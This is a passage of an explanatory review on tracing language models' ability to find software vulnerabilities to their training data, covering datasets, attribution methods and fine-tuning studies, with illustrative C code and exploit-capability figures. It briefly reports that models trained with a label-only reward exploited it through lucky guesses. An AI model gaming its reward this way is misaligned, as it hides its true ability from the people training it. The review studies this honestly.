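# Tracing a Language Model's Ability to Find Software Vulnerabilities to Its Training Data

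## How a language model learns to find vulnerabilities, and what tracing that skill means

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. Security researchers have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and by fuzzing, or feeding a program random input until it crashes. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now find them too, including zero-days, which are vulnerabilities previously unknown to the software's maintainers and the public. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data transfer tool cURL, described this recent change in KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*. His team received 185 security reports in 2025, many of them apparently machine-written, and fewer than 5% concerned real security problems. In the first three months of 2026, the team found and fixed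 more vulnerabilities than in either of the two previous years.

When a model finds a flaw that no person had reported, it can be hard to show which of its training data made that possible. This was fairly simple for the first machine-learned detectors, which *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes as neural networks that learned from representations of program code to predict whether a piece of code was vulnerable. Such a network learned its abilities from its set of examples. Researchers then moved to models that first learn from huge collections of ordinary text and source code, which made tracing harder because almost anything in those collections might have helped.

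### A small vulnerability

This invented function, in the programming language C, contains a well-known kind of flaw:

```c
void save_name(const char *name) {
    char buffer[16];
    strcpy(buffer, name);
}
```

The function sets aside 16 bytes of memory and copies a name into them without checking the name's length. A forty-character name runs past the end of that memory and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it, which can crash the program or, in bad cases, let whoever chose the name take control of it.

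To spot this, a reader has to understand the code, and in particular that `strcpy` keeps copying until it reaches a zero byte. It also helps to know this type of flaw, called a buffer overflow. The reader then has to trace where the name comes from, because an attacker could exploit the flaw if the name arrives over a network, but not if the program only passes in short names from a fixed list. In a real program, that path may run through dozens of functions in different files. After all this, the reader still has only a guess, which they can settle by running the program with a long name.

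Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe much the same routine for a model made by the AI developer Anthropic. The scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and instructions, provides an isolated computer containing the target software and its source code. The model reads the code, proposes a flaw, runs the software to check, adds debugging code where useful, and repeats. One of the zero-days it found, in the operating system FreeBSD, closely resembles the invented example. The code copied part of an incoming network packet into a 128-byte buffer, starting 32 bytes in, which left room for 96 bytes. The length check allowed 400 bytes, and nobody noticed the flaw for 17 years.

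A search for missing length checks would have missed the flaw in that code, because the check was present and only the arithmetic was wrong. This matters for tracing because the parts of the skill could come from quite different data. A model might learn to read C from ordinary programs, to recognize the type of flaw from security articles, and to test its guesses from exercises unrelated to security.

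### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An exploit is a working program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Writing one is a separate job from finding the vulnerability. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software security company Corridor, told KIOS that "finding bugs is not making the bugs exploitable."

Anthropic's own tests show the difference between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, because they start from vulnerabilities that had already been found. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding them. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that the model had found, and all of them were real. But when Opus 4.6 was given vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and counted 181 working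 exploits. Anthropic was reporting on its own products, but the gap is too large to be explained by generous scoring.

Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it also require different evidence. For memory errors such as the overflow above, a standard tool can confirm the vulnerability as soon as the program misbehaves. An exploit has to achieve something, usually against defences designed to stop it. Test designers therefore often measure exploitation separately. In the ExploitGym test, the model is told about a vulnerability in advance and has to exploit it on a remote target. OpenAI's specialised model GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on this test, against 32.1% for its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The 81 flaws in the title are a separate result about finding vulnerabilities.

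Finding vulnerabilities covers several tasks. Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, reviewed 227 studies and found that researchers most commonly treat the task as classification, in which the model is given code and answers whether it is vulnerable or which type of flaw it has. The review separates this from locating the flaw, estimating its severity and repairing it. Labelling a short function is much easier to set up and score than searching an operating system, and a training set that improves the first may not improve the second. It seems safest to treat evidence about classification, open-ended search and exploitation separately until someone shows that performance on one predicts performance on the others.

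### The training stages and the data in each

Developers of the strongest models publish little about what they train on, as ByteDance noted of the leading proprietary models in *Seed-Coder* (2025), its report on a family of openly released coding models. Much of what outsiders know about the stages of training therefore comes from open projects. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Olmo 3 is well behind the strongest models of 2026, and its training process is a guide to the order of the stages more than to the data other developers use.

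**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text and code one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Olmo 3's pretraining mix holds about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents and 6.89% from code on the hosting site GitHub. Several possible sources of the skill enter the training data at this stage.

Public code is the largest of them. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) puts The Stack v2, a widely used open collection, at about 900 billion tokens in more than 600 programming languages. A model could plausibly learn to find some vulnerabilities from code alone, without any security text. After training on millions of careful buffer copies, it should predict a length check and would then assign a lower probability to code that lacks one. How much of the skill develops this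 way is an open question.

Commit history is a more direct source of training for this skill. A fix commit records a change that repairs a vulnerability, and anyone can recover both the flawed and the repaired code from it. ByteDance collected 74 million commits of all kinds from 140,000 well-maintained repositories, about 100 billion tokens after cleaning, and used them in a later phase of Seed-Coder's pretraining. Each training example gives the model a commit message and the surrounding project, and the model has to predict which files changed and how. For a fix commit, the model is given a description of the problem and has to produce the repair. Someone looking for vulnerabilities starts with neither, so the exercise is close to that skill but not the same.

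Training data also includes text about security, such as CVE entries, which are numbered public records of known vulnerabilities, articles and course material. It also includes many published write-ups of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a player recovers a hidden string from a deliberately flawed system. All of this is a small amount of text for pretraining. Kaniewski and colleagues count over 40,000 CVE entries published in 2024. If each were 200 tokens long, they would total 8 million tokens, or roughly one part in 740,000 of Olmo 3's mix. Ettinger and colleagues follow the principle that a small but valuable source may have no impact in pretraining and is more useful later. By that reasoning, a developer who cared about security text would save it for a later stage or repeat it many times.

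**Midtraining and continued pretraining** are the stages where small sources can have a noticeable effect. Olmo 3's developers chose 100 billion tokens of midtraining data to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. They deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, which used to appear only in later stages, so it can be hard to identify even the stage that taught a skill. Continued pretraining trains a finished base model further on text from one field, and security is an obvious candidate.

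**Post-training** covers the later stages, which use example answers and rewards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses much of the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million example answers followed by 150,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One set of Python programming exercises supplies 186,345 of the example answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it based on each attempt's score. Bug-fixing and capture-the-flag tasks suit this stage because attempts can be checked automatically. A project's own tests can score a bug fix, and a capture-the-flag answer either matches the hidden string or doesn't.

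Reinforcement learning also produces new training data. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of an attempt, including the commands the model ran and their output, and developers can train on the successful ones. Tracing a skill to a trajectory therefore leads back to an earlier version of the model, a task and a scoring rule, rather than to a web page or anything else a person wrote.

Companies give different accounts of how much of this training they aim at security. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the company trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for tasks such as finding zero-days and developing chains of exploits. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Even GPT-5.6-Cyber was built on a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol,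 so the extra training can account only for the difference between the two and leaves much of the skill unexplained.

### Three things "traced to its data" can mean

People use the phrase for three different claims.

The first claim is that a **match** exists, meaning that the training data contains a text that resembles or supports what the model produced. Anyone with access to the data can look for one with a search engine.

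The second claim, **influence**, is that the model would be worse at the task if developers had left certain data out. Nobody has trained a model without that data, so the direct way to check the claim is to train one.

The third concerns **provenance**, the record of where data came from and how developers processed it. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a good example, StarcoderData, which contains 783 GB of code, 54 GB of GitHub discussions of bugs and requests, and 32 GB of commits. Its creators track the origin of the code, respect requests for removal, and offer tools for checking a model's output against the collection.

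*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the first two claims. It calls a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it helped cause the output, and notes that researchers had been using "attribution" for both. Methods for finding influential data can pick out texts with no visible connection to the output, and supporting texts can come from outside the training data.

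In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the passages that state a fact and the passages that influence a model to recall it, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while a method that estimates influence was better at finding passages that changed the model. The researchers tested influence by training the model for one more step on each passage and checking whether the right answer became more probable. Many of the influential passages never stated the fact, but reinforced what the model already tended to predict about common names or types of relation. The influential passages matched those stating the fact more closely as models grew larger and trained on more text.

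That is mildly encouraging for tracing facts, but its implications for tracing a skill are less clear. A single sentence can state where a college is, but not how to follow an unchecked length through forty functions, so there is much less for a search to match. There is even less with zero-days. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model cannot have seen an unknown vulnerability in its training data, which rules out a matching report of the flaw itself, but not texts about similar flaws.

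Each of the three claims can hold without the others. Suppose a model flags the function `save_name`. The training data may well contain a match, such as a blog post about the same mistake, but if ten thousand other pages explain buffer overflows, deleting the post would change nothing. A large set of exercises in debugging spreadsheets might have taught the model to check its guesses by running code. Removing that set would hurt, even though it contains no C code and never mentions buffers or security. A developer might have perfect records of where the post and the exercises came from without knowing how either affected the model. A developer might also prove by retraining that a batch of files mattered after losing all record of who wrote them.

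Influence is the hardest of the three to establish. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, judge that repeatedly retraining a model on different subsets of its data gives the most accurate answers but is too expensive for large language models. Repeating only a late stage of training is more manageable. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on an unwanted behaviour unrelated to hacking. The researchers altered a set of 378,341 preference pairs and retrained from the checkpoint saved just before the model was trained on that set. They used OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, because in their view no other recent and competitive family of open models came with the necessary data and checkpoints.

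### Why people want to trace the skill

The most practical reason to trace this skill is to decide what to leave out of the training data. Some choices need no tracing. StarcoderData, for example, already excludes malicious code. Fix commits are much harder to judge, because they plausibly teach a model both to repair software and to attack it, and a developer would want to know how much of each ability the model would lose without them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution methods should be tested on decisions like this, and warns that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to show it next. A similar warning probably applies to removing examples, since other documents may teach the same thing.

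Developers would also like to foresee a dangerous skill before training ends. One month before the release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best public evidence still came from a model it described as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. If the company had known which parts of training build the skill of exploitation, it could have watched for the change at intermediate checkpoints or run a small trial first. But Cheng and colleagues think attribution might increase large-scale risk, because a developer who knows which data builds a capability can use that knowledge to build more of it.

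Finally, tracing matters for deciding who is responsible for harm. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's network, investigators may ask whether the developer trained it on exploit code, and whether that made any difference. Outsiders can rarely check. Cheng and colleagues list the incentives to keep training data private, including competitive advantage, legal liability and the privacy of the people in the data, and in 2024 they thought it highly unlikely that governments would force disclosure. Access to the data would not settle every dispute either. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim. A developer could do the same with the three meanings of tracing. It could search its data for a matching exploit, find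 none, and truthfully report that, even if retraining the model without capture-the-flag exercises would have removed most of the skill.

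## Studies that train models on labelled vulnerable code

One way to measure a dataset's influence on a model is to compare the model before and after training on it. Researchers have done this for years with small models and large collections of functions, each labelled vulnerable or safe. Most of these studies test classification rather than open-ended search. Their results depend heavily on the labels, most of which were assigned using a shortcut.

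### From fix commits to labels

Labelling a function by hand requires an expert to read much of the surrounding code. SVEN, a hand-labelled dataset, has only 1,606 functions and covers nine types of flaw. To get hundreds of thousands of examples, dataset builders use fix commits. As *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes, they usually label the old version of each changed function as vulnerable, and label the new version and any functions the commit left unchanged as safe.

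The datasets differ mainly in how their creators found the commits. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) reports that BigVul's creators followed links from CVE entries to the commits that fixed the vulnerabilities. Devign's creators searched GitHub commits for security keywords and then checked the results by hand. DiverseVul's creators used the same labelling rule as BigVul's.

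The rule works well when a commit changes only the flawed code. This invented commit does two things at once. A minus sign marks an old line and a plus sign marks its replacement:

```diff
 void save_name(const char *name) {
     char buffer[16];
-    strcpy(buffer, name);
+    snprintf(buffer, sizeof buffer, "%s", name);
 }

 void print_total(int n) {
-    int total = n;
-    printf("%d\n", total);
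+    printf("%d\n", n);
 }
```

The change to `save_name` fixes the buffer overflow from the earlier example, while the change to `print_total` only removes an unnecessary variable. Under the rule, both old functions count as vulnerable, so the dataset labels the harmless old version of `print_total` "vulnerable" and the almost identical new version "safe". To fit those labels, a model would have to learn to treat an unnecessary variable as a sign of a vulnerability.

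The rule can also label a vulnerable function safe, as it does when the same file contains an untouched function with the same unchecked `strcpy`. Croft and colleagues found both kinds of error in real data. In one commit to the video software FFmpeg, developers had replaced a number in the supposedly vulnerable line with a named constant of the same value. BigVul also contained some functions labelled both safe and vulnerable, because the rule labelled them safe based on a commit made before anyone reported the flaw.

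### How many labels are wrong

Croft and colleagues audited BigVul, Devign and two datasets labelled in other ways, D2A and Juliet. D2A takes its labels from an automatic code checker and counts a warning as a real flaw if it disappears after a bug fix. Juliet consists of artificial programs generated to contain known flaws. The researchers drew 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset. Two of the researchers independently read the commit and the code, judged whether the changed lines were related to the reported vulnerability, and then settled their disagreements.

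They judged 80% of the labels correct in Devign, 54.3% in BigVul, 28.6% in D2A and 100% in Juliet. The range of 20% to 71% in the paper's summary is therefore the share of vulnerable labels that were wrong in the three real-world datasets.

Almost half of the errors in BigVul came from commits that were not the repair, largely because BigVul's creators had traced many vulnerability reports about the Chromium browser to the wrong change. The rest came from unrelated edits and from tidying done alongside a repair. In Devign, unrelated edits like the one to `print_total` were the most common cause, though they accounted for only 6 of the 14 wrong labels.

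In their own audit, Ding and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether the function itself contained a vulnerability. Three annotators examined 50 functions per dataset and decided by majority vote. For BigVul and DiverseVul, Ding and colleagues reused figures from an earlier audit with much the same method.

| Dataset | Functions | Vulnerable labels judged correct, 2023 audit | Vulnerable labels judged correct, 2024 figures |
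|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 27,318 | 80% | 24% |
| BigVul | 188,636 | 54% | 25% |
| DiverseVul | | | 60% |
| D2A | 1,295,623 | 29% | |
| Juliet | 253,002 | 100% | |
| PrimeVul | 235,768 | | 86% and 92%, for its two labelling methods |

The two results for Devign are too far apart to be sampling error, but the studies' different standards probably explain much of the gap. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed lines were relevant to the reported flaw, counted doubtful cases as correct, and did not check whether anyone could exploit the flaw. Ding and colleagues rejected a function if the flaw was spread across several functions. They also concluded that many of Devign's commits did not fix security vulnerabilities. By either standard, a "vulnerable" label in these datasets often means little more than that somebody edited the function during a security fix.

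Models also learn these labelling mistakes. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul, a detector built on the small code model CodeBERT, and tested it on the functions they had checked by hand. All of those functions were originally labelled vulnerable, so every function the detector flagged counted as correct under the old labels. With corrected labels, precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A. These falls are close to the shares of wrong labels, which suggests that the detector was about as likely to flag a mislabelled function as a real vulnerability.

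### Copies in both training and test

Code is highly repetitive, and a dataset that draws on many versions of the same project is even more so. If a function appears in both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by memorizing it. Croft and colleagues found that near-copies with the same label made up about 10% of Devign, 17% of BigVul, 84% of Juliet and 98% of D2A.

The effect on scores varied just as widely. Croft and colleagues measured LineVul's performance by the correlation between its predictions and the labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When they removed the copies shared between the test set and the training data, the score on D2A dropped from 0.774 to 0.141. The score on BigVul barely changed, so a high rate of copying does not always inflate the score.

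*R+R* (Yadav and Wilson, 2025), which replicated VulRepair and similar models, found that copying had a much larger effect. VulRepair repairs vulnerabilities rather than finding them. It reads a function with the flawed lines marked and writes new code, which counts as correct only if it exactly matches the developers' repair. Its creators combined BigVul with CVEfixes, a similar dataset that overlaps with it. Yadav and Wilson became suspicious because some of the model's repairs depended on information found only in the correct answer.

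VulRepair's published accuracy was 44%. Yadav and Wilson retrained it six times with different random seeds and got an average of 40.42% on the original data. They then found that 796 of the 1,615 distinct test examples were also in the training set. When they removed those examples from the training set, average accuracy fell to 8.91%. When they removed them from the test set instead, average accuracy was 13.17%. The two measurements differ slightly because the second used more training data and a smaller test set, but accuracy fell by at least two thirds in both.

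Yadav and Wilson also trained on more than half a million fixes for ordinary bugs, about a hundred times the size of the cleaned set of vulnerability repairs. The percentages below are exact-match rates on the cleaned test.

| Model | Vulnerability repairs only | Ordinary bug fixes only | Bug fixes, then vulnerability repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulRepair | 10.27% | 6.55% | 18.67% |
| CodeBERT | 5.38% | 11.76% | 24.55% |
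| GraphCodeBERT | 6.25% | 11.76% | 25.42% |
| UniXcoder | 6.18% | 11.31% | 26.07% |

Three of the four models learned more about repairing vulnerabilities from ordinary bug fixes alone than from the vulnerability data. Because the two datasets differ in size, this is a poor comparison of how much each kind of data helps per example. But it shows that data with no security label can account for a good part of a security skill. A search for security texts in the training data would miss that contribution.

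### PrimeVul and the paired test

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to fix the problems with labels and copies. They merged the commits from BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, and left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security. They stripped the spacing from each function so that copies with different formatting would match, then deleted the duplicates.

They then accepted a function as vulnerable only under one of two conditions:

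- The function was the only one that the commit changed.
- The description in the US National Vulnerability Database named the function, or named its file when the commit changed no other function there.

The invented commit above fails the first condition because it changes two functions. It could still enter the dataset if the official description named `save_name`, but `print_total` would then not be labelled vulnerable. This stricter selection left 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects.

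The data is also split by date, with the oldest 80% used for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing. Functions from the same commit always stay in the same set. With a random split, a model can train on a repaired function and then be tested on the older, flawed version. Someone looking for new vulnerabilities would never have the repaired version to learn from.

The most demanding part is the paired test, which matches a flawed function with its repaired version. The two share at least 80% of their text, and the model has to label the flawed one vulnerable and the repaired one safe. A model that has only learned what risky code tends to look like will usually give both the same label. Flipping a coin for each function would get 25% of the pairs right.

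Ding and colleagues report F1 scores for StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the model catches. After training on BigVul, StarCoder2 had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul's own test and 3.09% on PrimeVul's. Training on PrimeVul instead raised its F1 on PrimeVul's test to 18.05%, but the model was still far from useful. Its accuracy was 97.02%, slightly below the 97.3% it would have scored by answering "safe" every time, since only 695 of the 25,911 test functions are vulnerable.

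In the paired test, the PrimeVul-trained StarCoder2 classified both functions correctly in 13 of 564 pairs and both incorrectly in 7. It classified both as safe in 498 pairs and both as vulnerable in the remaining 46. The larger GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, did no better than random guessing.

The fall in F1 from 68% to 3% has several causes, though it is often cited to show how little these models had learned. PrimeVul has cleaner labels, no exact copies, newer test code and a smaller share of vulnerable functions, which lowers F1 even for an equally good detector. The paired results are stronger evidence that the models had learned little, because half of the functions in that test are vulnerable and the model has to distinguish each one from its repaired version.

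### Results on PrimeVul since 2024

Those results are from 2024, on models that are now old. Later systems have done better, though progress on the pairs has been slow. *VulInstruct* (2025), which draws on written security specifications, reports an F1 of 45.0% and 17.2% of pairs correct, about a third better than the best system it was compared with. *AEGIS* (2026) again found that small models fine-tuned on PrimeVul could barely separate the pairs. AEGIS itself needs no training on the dataset, and neither do several other recent systems, which rely on a general model and focus on how it is prompted. In *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a framework in which several model instances debate the code outperformed detectors trained on PrimeVul.

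*Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, September 2026) compares detectors that look up descriptions or examples of known vulnerabilities and add them to the model's input. Researchers can change the retrieved material while keeping the model's training fixed, which separates the skill that comes from training from the skill that comes from the retrieved material. Of the 31 studies the team found, only six supplied enough code and documentation to run.

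They tested five of these systems on PrimeVul's pairs with up to 22 openly available models, from about 3 to 32 billion parameters. The best combination got 22% of pairs right, which is worse than random guessing. A system that leans towards one answer can score this low and still have some ability to recognise vulnerable code, but it is no use as a detector. F1 can overstate a system's ability. One system using Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.67 but got essentially none of the pairs right, because it called almost everything vulnerable.

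When the researchers supplied the relevant knowledge directly instead of relying on the search, pairwise accuracy rose to only 0.51. Information about the right kind of flaw was therefore not enough for these models, which still had to determine whether the code contained it. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the versions with extra training on code did not consistently beat the general ones.

None of these studies tests the strongest models of 2026. Testing on single functions may also limit any model's score. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that some PrimeVul examples lack the surrounding code needed to decide whether they are vulnerable, and that some labels are still wrong.

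### Training models to explain the flaw

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. One is VulnLLM-R, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its training set has 12,967 pieces of code from six existing collections, including Juliet and a filtered part of PrimeVul, with roughly equal numbers of vulnerable and safe examples. Because a model can't learn to reason from labels alone, Nie and colleagues asked two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to analyse each example and kept the analyses that reached the right answer. Where both models failed on every attempt, the researchers wrote general advice about that type of flaw and asked again, which recovered about 30% more examples.

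VulnLLM-R outscored both of its teacher models and the commercial models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the researchers' own test. It also beat a version trained on the same code with answers but no reasoning, most clearly on types of flaw that were missing from the training data. Its base model did poorly, so the added training helped.

The comparison with commercial models calls for some caution because the test code came from the same collections as VulnLLM-R's training code. The researchers removed overlapping passages, but the training would still have prepared the model better for the style of that code. VulnLLM-R's good results on Java, a language absent from its vulnerability training, have a similar weakness because all the Java tests came from Juliet, which had also supplied artificial C and C++ programs for training. A version with tools found 15 zero-days in five widely used projects,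 which is a stronger sign of general skill, but that version had additional training on trajectories from o3.

The failed attempts that Nie and colleagues describe are at least as useful for tracing. Training on the original PrimeVul set produced poor models. Using only repaired functions as safe examples encouraged shortcuts, so the researchers added ordinary code that had never had a known vulnerability. Adding general examples of reasoning about code did not help. Yadav and Wilson seem to have found the opposite with ordinary bug fixes, although the tasks also differ. Nie and colleagues suspect that their base model had already seen a lot of similar material in pretraining. If so, the same data can have a large effect on one model and almost none on another.

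How researchers process data can matter as much as which data they choose. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, built OpenVul, which has 15,594 training examples from flawed and repaired functions. They added surrounding code, such as type definitions and the functions that each example calls. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on explanations that DeepSeek-R1 produced in one of two ways.

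In the first method, DeepSeek-R1 was given only the code and made eight attempts at analysing it, and another model discarded the wrong analyses. In the second method, DeepSeek-R1 was also given the CVE description and the repair, and wrote an explanation consistent with them. The first method gave a pairwise score about three times as high as the second. Models trained by the second method tended to name CVE entries and flaw types that had no basis in the code, presumably because DeepSeek-R1 had been given such details and they had not. A list of data sources would look much the same for models trained by either method.

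Li and colleagues got their best results from reinforcement learning. Their method, group relative policy optimization, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each score with the rest of the group. For $G$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the adjustment for answer $i$ depends on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

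Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are right and score $+1$, and six are wrong and score $-1$. The mean is $-0.5$ and the standard deviation about $0.87$, so each right answer gets $A_i \approx 1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. Training then makes the right answers more likely. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that example. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

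Results also depend on what the model is rewarded for. Rewarding only the right label rewards lucky guesses too, and Li and colleagues found that models exploited this. The models did better when a judge model compared their explanations with the CVE description and the repair, and rewarded an answer only if it identified the actual cause. *VULPO* (2025) similarly criticizes rewards that treat all correct predictions alike. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) replaces the judge with fixed rules based on a map of the program's structure, so scoring takes less compute and is more predictable.

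Nie and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but it made their model worse. They trained it on examples that its teacher models had failed, and gave full reward for a vulnerable function only if the model also named the right type of flaw. The model became more likely to call code safe. This result probably conflicts less with OpenVul than it seems to, since Li and colleagues also found that crude rewards worked badly.

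### From a small detector to a frontier model

These experiments can support causal claims. When researchers start from one base model and change only one thing about its training, they can attribute the difference in results to that change, at least for that model and test. Such experiments have shown that cleaner labels help and that models learn more from worked reasoning than from answers alone.

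The 12,967 examples supplied only part of what VulnLLM-R learned, because its reasoning came from two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The examples selected and directed the teachers' knowledge, and the written advice added some more. Tracing the ability further would require knowing how the teachers learned to analyse code.

Extrapolating to a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is harder still. Adding labelled examples to a model that performs poorly shows how much they help when the model has little else to draw on. A frontier model may have read the same fix commits during pretraining, along with a vast amount of other code, and may have learned to test its guesses in later training. Removing the labelled examples could greatly reduce its ability to find vulnerabilities, or the effect could be too small to notice. We cannot tell which from the gains of a 4- or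 7-billion-parameter detector, and most of those gains are in classification, not in open-ended search or exploitation.

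## Experiments that add security texts and solved hacking tasks

Researchers have also continued pretraining on security texts and fine-tuned models on records of solved hacking exercises. Both usually raise test scores, but the data may have taught the model something it did not know or led it to use an ability it already had.

A model that hasn't learned that `strcpy` ignores the size of its destination can't find the flaw in the earlier function `save_name`, and a page of C documentation would help. Another model may have learned this but stop after reading the code, without running the program on a long name. A few examples of running programs might change that habit and raise its score as much as the documentation would raise the first model's. Most of the second model's skill would still have come from earlier training, so a developer who left out the examples would remove only its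 habit of running programs and not what it had learned about `strcpy`.

### Security writing as extra pretraining

Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 36 trillion tokens. They used a classifier to select security pages totaling about 89.8 billion tokens from FineWeb, an open collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text. The selected pages made up about 0.6% of the collection. To keep the model from forgetting other subjects, they mixed in general educational text at a replay ratio of 30%. They removed near-copies and divided the mixture into 20 parts, but trained on only five to save computing time. Those five held 11.7 billion tokens, including the general text. They then added about 0.85 billion tokens from sources they had chosen themselves, such as security frameworks, tutorials and tool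 manuals.

They also trained one version on the web mixture alone and another on curated text alone. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly before post-training.

| Test | Qwen3-8B-Base | Web mixture only | Curated text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching CVE descriptions to types of flaw | 63.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Questions about common vulnerabilities | 75.1 | 81.3 | 85.5 | 87.2 |
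| Average of seven other outside tests | 84.1 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Average of all nine outside tests | 80.8 | 82.7 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| RedSage's own test | 84.2 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 85.1 |

Two tests accounted for four fifths of the gain on the outside tests. In the matching test, the model reads a description of a vulnerability and must give the number for that type of flaw in a standard catalogue. For `save_name`, the answer would be CWE-120, which covers copying data without checking its size. Learning the catalogue's numbers raises this score but doesn't help a model notice a missing length check. An experiment could separate these two skills by giving Qwen3-8B-Base the catalogue along with each question. If its score then rose to RedSage's level, the extra training had mostly supplied facts that the model could have looked up.

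The small gain on RedSage's own test is more surprising. Suryanto and colleagues generated the test's 30,000 multiple-choice questions from the same curated documents they used for training, yet the model improved by less than one point. Qwen3 seems to have been able to answer most of the questions already. This is plausible because, if 0.6% of its 36 trillion training tokens concerned security, as in FineWeb, it had been trained on more than 200 billion security tokens before RedSage added 12.5 billion.

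RedSage's scores for "skills" and "tools" come from multiple-choice questions. A further 240 open questions require written answers, which another model grades. None of the tests in the RedSage experiments requires a model to find a flaw in a program or operate a computer, so they don't measure gains on hands-on tasks.

### What similar models gained

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes Foundation-Sec-8B, which the networking company Cisco made by training Llama-3.1-8B on 5.1 billion tokens of security text. Its gains follow a similar pattern. The score for matching descriptions to flaw types rose from 63.0% to 72.0%, slightly above the 70.9% of Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large. Accuracy on questions about threat intelligence rose from 62.3% to 66.2%. The score on CyberMetric, a general test of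 security knowledge, stayed at 84.8%, well below the larger model's 91.8%, and the score on another security test fell by about one point. The small model apparently learned the catalogue of flaw types well but gained little broader knowledge of security.

Kassianik and colleagues also found that FineWeb's language filter would throw out useful security material such as CVE descriptions, which might explain why the catalogue had been a weak spot. Security writing is full of code, abbreviations and sentence fragments, so automatic filters often mistake it for text in a language other than English. RedSage's web text came from FineWeb, which may partly explain why its curated text helped so much more on the matching test. If the base models' own training data had lost the same kind of material, the improvement would be a fairly good example of models gaining new knowledge.

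Gains of this kind can also come from the way a test is given. *Primus* (2025), which describes a collection of security texts from the security company Trend Micro, reports a 15.88% improvement on combined security tests after continued pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Suryanto and colleagues tested the same pair of models, the average rose from 68.5% to 71.7%, and about nine tenths of the rise came from one test, SecEval, where the score rose from 35.4% to 61.2%. But the original Llama-3.1-8B, without any added security text, scored 54.3% on SecEval when its prompt included five worked examples. Much of the knowledge was evidently present before the security texts were added, but the instruction-following version had trouble producing it in its answers.

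RedSage's largest reported gain has a similar problem. After post-training, RedSage scored 5.59 points higher on the outside security tests than Qwen3-8B, which is Qwen's own post-trained version of the same base model. It also scored 7.4 points higher on general tests such as mathematics and common sense. Before post-training, it had scored slightly worse than the base model on such tests, so post-training evidently improved its general scores. To find out how much the security data contributed, researchers would have to give Qwen3-8B-Base the same general post-training without the security material.

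### Training on solved capture-the-flag tasks

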